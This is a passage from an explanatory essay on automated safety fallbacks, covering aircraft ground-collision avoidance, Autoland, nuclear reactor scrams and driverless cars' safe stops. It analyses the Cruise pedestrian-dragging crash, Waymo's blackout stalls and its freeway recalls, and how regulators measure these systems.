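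The real rate may be lower than the measured one because Van Nuys had many training flights, a few activations came from faulty position data, and the reconstruction ignored wind. Some activations were arguably justified, for example when a pilot practised an emergency landing away from any runway. But even a tenth of the measured rate would be too high for a system whose first requirement is to do no harm, because an unexpected climbing turn just before touchdown is dangerous in itself.

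The two results have a common cause. Most simulated recoveries cleared the ground by more than the intended 50 feet, so the software usually acted earlier than it had to. Hook and colleagues suggest giving up some protection to reduce interruptions. Predicting the path more accurately might increase protection and also reduce interruptions.

### An aeroplane that landed itself

If a pilot can no longer fly, Garmin's Emergency Autoland can choose an airport, inform air traffic control and land the aircraft. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, according to the aviation publisher AIN (2026).

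According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026), the Autoland system engaged automatically after the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious, but they let it finish the flight because they were in cloud, over mountains and picking up ice. Early headlines, collected in OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency*, wrongly described an incapacitated pilot.

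The pilots were conscious, so the activation was a false alarm. Autoland cannot detect whether a pilot is conscious. It activated because the cabin air was thin, which would have been a good sign of danger if the masks had failed. The false alarm did no harm here because Autoland flew well enough that the pilots preferred to leave it in control. The landing shows that Autoland can handle a real flight in bad weather, but it has not yet had to save someone who was unconscious. By August 2026 it was on more than 2,000 aeroplanes, according to AIN.

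### Reactors that shut themselves down

The fallback in a nuclear reactor is a rapid shutdown, or scram. If a measurement such as pressure or neutron level crosses a limit, control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also trigger a scram by hand.

A reactor core still produces heat after a shutdown because the fission products keep decaying. The heat is about 6 per cent of full power just after the shutdown, about 1 per cent an hour later and half a per cent after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180, 30 and 15 megawatts. Pumps or other cooling systems have to remove this heat when the plant no longer generates its own electricity and depends on the grid or emergency generators.

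A scram alone does not bring a reactor to a state it can hold indefinitely. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. Then a valve stuck open, coolant escaped, the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, all three running reactors shut down when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled the power supply for cooling, and their cores melted.

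Every scram therefore puts a load on the equipment that must cool the core, and the equipment has a small chance of failing each time. Suppose that chance is 1 in 100,000. A reactor with five unplanned scrams a year then has a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 from this cause, while one with a scram every two years has a risk of 1 in 200,000. This is why the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats frequent shutdowns as a warning sign even if every one of them went well. It calculates

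rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 / hours critical in the same period.

The scram rate is the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours that a reactor is critical, meaning that its chain reaction sustains itself. Seven thousand hours is about 80 per cent of a year, so the rate is roughly the number of scrams per year of operation. A rate above 3 leads to additional inspections, and there are more serious thresholds at 6 and 25. A reactor that was critical for 8,000 hours has a rate of 2.6 with three scrams and 3.5 with four. US reactors averaged several unplanned scrams a year in the early 1980s and now average less than one.

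The indicator includes scrams that operators trigger by hand. This makes sense because they put the same load on the cooling equipment, but counting them could tempt an operator to hesitate before pressing the button. A low scram rate could also result from limits that are too lax, so the indicator is useful only together with other evidence. The commission separately tracks how reliable the emergency cooling and power systems are.

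### Obstacles that stay where they are

Auto GCAS and reactor shutdowns both work in unusually favourable conditions. Engineers know the physics of a pull-up and of a chain reaction very well. Each fallback does much the same thing every time, so engineers can test it repeatedly. Each monitor checks quantities that instruments measure directly, such as height and pressure, and does not have to interpret a scene.

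Auto GCAS mainly has to avoid the ground, which does not move and can be mapped in advance. Engineers can also choose whether the map's errors tend to be high or low. The NASA map in the Cessna study uses a compression method that raises the terrain slightly, by about 15 feet over most of the test area, so its errors mostly make the software act too early instead of too late.

Avoiding other aircraft is much harder. Burns's team built a companion system for this that chooses among nine manoeuvres, because a pull-up could itself cause a collision. The aircraft have to coordinate their manoeuvres by radio. The system relied on pods that F-16s often carry in training, so it could protect them only from aircraft with the same equipment. In July 2015 an F-16 collided with a civilian Cessna, killing both people in the Cessna, which would not have carried such a pod.

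## The service record of driverless cars that stop when unsure

A driverless car has to avoid far more obstacles than an F-16 does, many of them moving. But it can stop, so operators use stopping as their main fallback. The stops have probably prevented some crashes, but they have also left cars blocking ambulances. In one case, a manoeuvre meant to end in a safe stop badly injured a pedestrian.

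### What counts as a safe stop

A "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, the document in which the standards body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. A level 3 car may rely on a person in the driver's seat to take over, but a level 4 car has to reach the minimal risk condition on its own.

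The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 disclaims any role in defining safety. Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition, so that some stops would not qualify (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Smith writes that a car should arguably count as level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not.

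Under the United Nations regulation on lane-keeping, a car performing a minimum risk manoeuvre switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over. The United States does not yet have a federal performance standard for driverless cars, but NHTSA announced in July 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had begun to develop one. California's vehicle code requires an automated car to be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and the operator does not take control. These rules deal more with how a car stops than with how long it may stay stopped or what it may block.

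In practice, a driverless car that is in doubt usually goes through these steps:

1. The software cannot settle on an action that it classifies as safe, for example because the traffic lights are dark.
2. The car slows down or stops and sends a question to a remote helper, who can see what its cameras see.
3. The helper confirms the car's plan or suggests another. The software still does the driving, and it may reject the suggestion.
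4. If the car cannot continue, it pulls over, or stops in its lane if it finds nowhere better. Someone may then have to come and fetch it.

### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, crossed an intersection in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a pedestrian on the crosswalk ahead and knocked her into the Cruise car's lane. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from reports by outside investigators Cruise had hired.

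| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is doing 5.5 mph and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.8 | The paths predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider that possibility. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. |
| −2.0 | The software drops its track of her and from then on recognises her only intermittently. |
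| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid any contact. |
| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software classifies this as a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a standstill, with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over. |
| Within 5 | Remote helpers connect to the car's video and sound. |
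| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It might have gone on for as much as 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped against her legs.

The car had already stopped, and staying there would have been the right fallback. Instead, after a twentieth of a second, it began to pull over. That would have been reasonable after a side impact, which the software had wrongly inferred. The switching proof assumes that the estimate of the present state is correct, and here that assumption was false. The car behaved as designed, but its engineers had not designed it for this situation. The investigators found no fault in the hardware or software.

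Plenty of signs suggested that the estimate might be wrong. The software had lost track of a person a few feet away, and the car had just hit something. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them. It still did not treat the situation as uncertain. The investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

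Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a helper's approval before moving again. The helpers connected within five seconds and could see from the video that a pedestrian had landed on the bonnet, but by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting a few more seconds would probably have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had strongly criticised it when earlier cars stalled in traffic. If so, an effort to reduce the harm from too many stops made this stop more dangerous.

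California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, after officials complained that the company had not told them about the dragging. On 2 November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. Staying still would have been right in this case, but it would be wrong for a car stopped on a railway crossing.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

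On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends a remote helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer.

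Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service. Some signals went dark as early as noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above usual and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or return them to the depot.

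Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, and the cars made 1,593 such stops. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to fetch the cars in the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic jams and other drivers' erratic behaviour, so dark signals caused only some of them.

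City officials gave a harsher account at a hearing in March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. A new state law requires an answer within 30 seconds.

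In its January filing, Waymo mentioned only two cars that first responders had to move, and argued that the event raised no safety issue for the commission to address. At the hearing, a Waymo manager said "we did not perform well" in communicating with the city, KTVU reported.

Critics mostly blamed how Waymo ran the fleet. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Smith speculates that Waymo may have lacked a good way to rank and assign requests when its helpers received more than they could handle. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks,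 according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Remote helpers cannot assist a car that has lost its connection, however many of them are available.

Waymo has since changed its software so that staff can mark a region as blacked out, and cars there then request confirmation at dark signals less often. This should reduce needless waiting, but its effect on safety depends on how often helpers used to answer that the car should not go. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now also triggers an alarm at the company.

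### When the helpers fall behind

Waymo has about 70 remote helpers, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company declined to say at the hearing how many helpers it has for each car on the road.

Suppose 800 cars share 20 helpers and each answer takes half a minute, so the helpers can give 40 answers a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help about once every 40 minutes of driving. That makes about 20 requests a minute, so hardly any car has to wait.

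Now suppose the lights go out and each car asks for help once every 10 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the helpers can handle. A queue builds up until enough cars have stopped to bring the rate down to 40 a minute. At that point only 400 cars are driving, 20 are getting an answer, and 380 are waiting, for nine and a half minutes on average.

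Requests per mile have risen fourfold, and half the fleet has stopped. Doubling the number of helpers or halving the number of requests would remove most of the wait, and Waymo's software change is intended to do the latter. Every car in the example follows its rule correctly and would have no problem if no other car needed help.

### Stops with a common cause

A safety proof for one car does not show how many other cars will stop at the same moment, and a planner who assumes that cars stop independently can be badly wrong about that number.

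Suppose each of the 800 cars has a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck in any given hour. If the cars get stuck independently, about eight are stuck in a typical hour, and the chance of more than 20 is below 1 in 10,000. A city could cope with that. If instead something stops every car in one hour out of a hundred, and none gets stuck in the other 99, each car still has a 1 per cent chance per hour and the average is still eight. The proof for a single car holds in both cases, but in the second the city occasionally has 800 cars blocking its streets.

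Two people who meet a dark traffic light may react differently, but driverless cars with the same software tend to be unable to verify safety at the same kinds of places. They also share a pool of helpers and often a phone network. This similarity also affects calibration, because conformal methods can treat recorded drives as interchangeable examples, while the drives of 829 cars during one power cut are closer to one example than to 829.

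One stopped car can also cause others to stop. Smith noticed in pictures from the power cut that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, and suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. Like the robot that freezes in a crowd, a car at the back of the queue may have no safe path, because other cars in its fleet are blocking it.

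Heavy traffic, like a power cut, can strand many driverless cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. San Francisco officials worry most about an earthquake, when stopped cars could block evacuation routes. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reported this concern within days of the December power cut.

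These cases also weaken the assumption that stopping is a safe fallback. If the only rule is to avoid collisions, a stopped car can stay where it is indefinitely. If the rules also forbid blocking an ambulance, a car stopped in a narrow street is outside the safe set as soon as it can no longer get out of the way in time. Whether it can move in time depends on the cars around it, so a proof about one car alone is not enough to show that it is safe.

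### Blocked emergency vehicles and traffic cones

In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are extreme "edge cases" and said it would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter named no penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

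The Next Web mentions a police officer who was on the way to a mass shooting, and another who had to move a Waymo car in June so that crews could reach a gas explosion at an apartment building. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency officials in San Francisco and Austin had told regulators that the cars' performance was "backsliding". These officials deal with the failures and seldom notice the cars that get out of their way, so their testimony is weak evidence of a trend but much better evidence that the problem had not gone away.

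NHTSA's list mixes two opposite errors, driving into an emergency scene when the car should have stopped earlier and blocking an ambulance when it should have kept moving. Making the cars more cautious would reduce the first error and probably increase the second. To reduce both, the software has to recognise an emergency scene and determine which way to leave it.

People can also stop these cars on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed driverless taxis found that placing a traffic cone on a car's bonnet immobilised it until somebody removed the cone. This is an easy way to make a car abstain, and it requires none of the tampering with training data that attackers of classifiers have used. Stopping was defensible, since software that detects a large object on the bonnet cannot be sure that the view ahead is clear, but it allowed anyone with a cone to take a taxi out of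 service.

### Cars that entered closed freeway lanes

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a freeway lane closure and into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's description of the defect, also lists six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. It attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

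The second cause is harder to deal with. A monitor that checks for one hazard can block any action that might lead to it, but if every available action carries some risk, the software has to rank the risks. Stopping is also a poor default on a freeway. A car stopped in the lane is like the wall in the earlier example for a driver approaching from behind at 30 m/s, who needs 135 m to stop with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s².

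Waymo stopped driving on freeways, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that in one case, on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Waymo said that none of the incidents led to a collision or an injury. There were thirteen entries in the spring and eleven incidents in the autumn, but nobody can tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many freeway miles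 the cars drove in each period.

On 6 November a Waymo car also came to a traffic break, in which police hold back all lanes so that someone can clear debris from the road. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers then moved their cars to close the gap, and the Waymo went back to waiting with the other traffic.

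California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its other markets. On 20 November it issued a recall that covered 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. Rivers reports that at the end of the month the company was still working on a permanent solution and that the cars do not use freeways for the time being. Here the company abstains instead of the car. This works even if the software cannot detect when it is in trouble, because the car only has to identify which road it is on, but it also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well.

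A second recall on the same day concerned intersections where a police officer or city worker directs traffic by hand. Cars had stopped for the hand signals but failed to stay stopped. Waymo had fixed the defect by the time it filed the recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a late 2025 recall over cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on too soon. In these cases the car recognised that it should stop but started again too soon. A latched monitor would have kept the car stationary until, for example, the bus switched off its lights or a helper gave permission, but it would also have sent more requests to the helpers.

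### What Waymo's crash comparison measures

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Rivers gives the company's figure for serious crashes as 95 per cent fewer.

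The comparison is between the cars' crashes per mile and a human benchmark for the places where they operate. Researchers derive such benchmarks mainly from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so they have to estimate the number missed. This adds some uncertainty to the 82 per cent, but an error large enough to erase the difference seems unlikely.

Waymo's published comparison uses benchmarks for surface streets, as the company notes in another document for the utilities commission, so it does not show how safe the cars were on freeways. It is also too early to compare deaths. American drivers have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so about three would be expected in 270 million miles. Even if the cars had no deaths over that distance, their true rate could still be close to the human one.

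A stop counts in the comparison only if it leads to a crash that involves the stopped car, such as when a driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo. The comparison excludes collisions between other cars trying to get around it, and delays such as a patient waiting 40 minutes for an ambulance. The low crash rate is therefore compatible with the blocked streets, and the two may partly have the same cause, since a car that waits whenever it is unsure will hit fewer things and block traffic more often.

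The comparison also cannot show how many crashes the stops prevent, because it sets Waymo's whole service, including the sensors, driving software, helpers and choice of streets, against people who are sometimes tired or drunk. To measure the effect of the stops, Waymo would have to run some cars without them, which no regulator would allow.

Regulators could learn more about the harm the stops cause by counting them, as they do with reactor scrams. California's utilities commission already requires companies to report their two-minute stoppages every quarter. Waymo at first refused to disclose its total for the day of the power cut. It later disclosed the total but said it still considers the stoppage data in its quarterly reports confidential.
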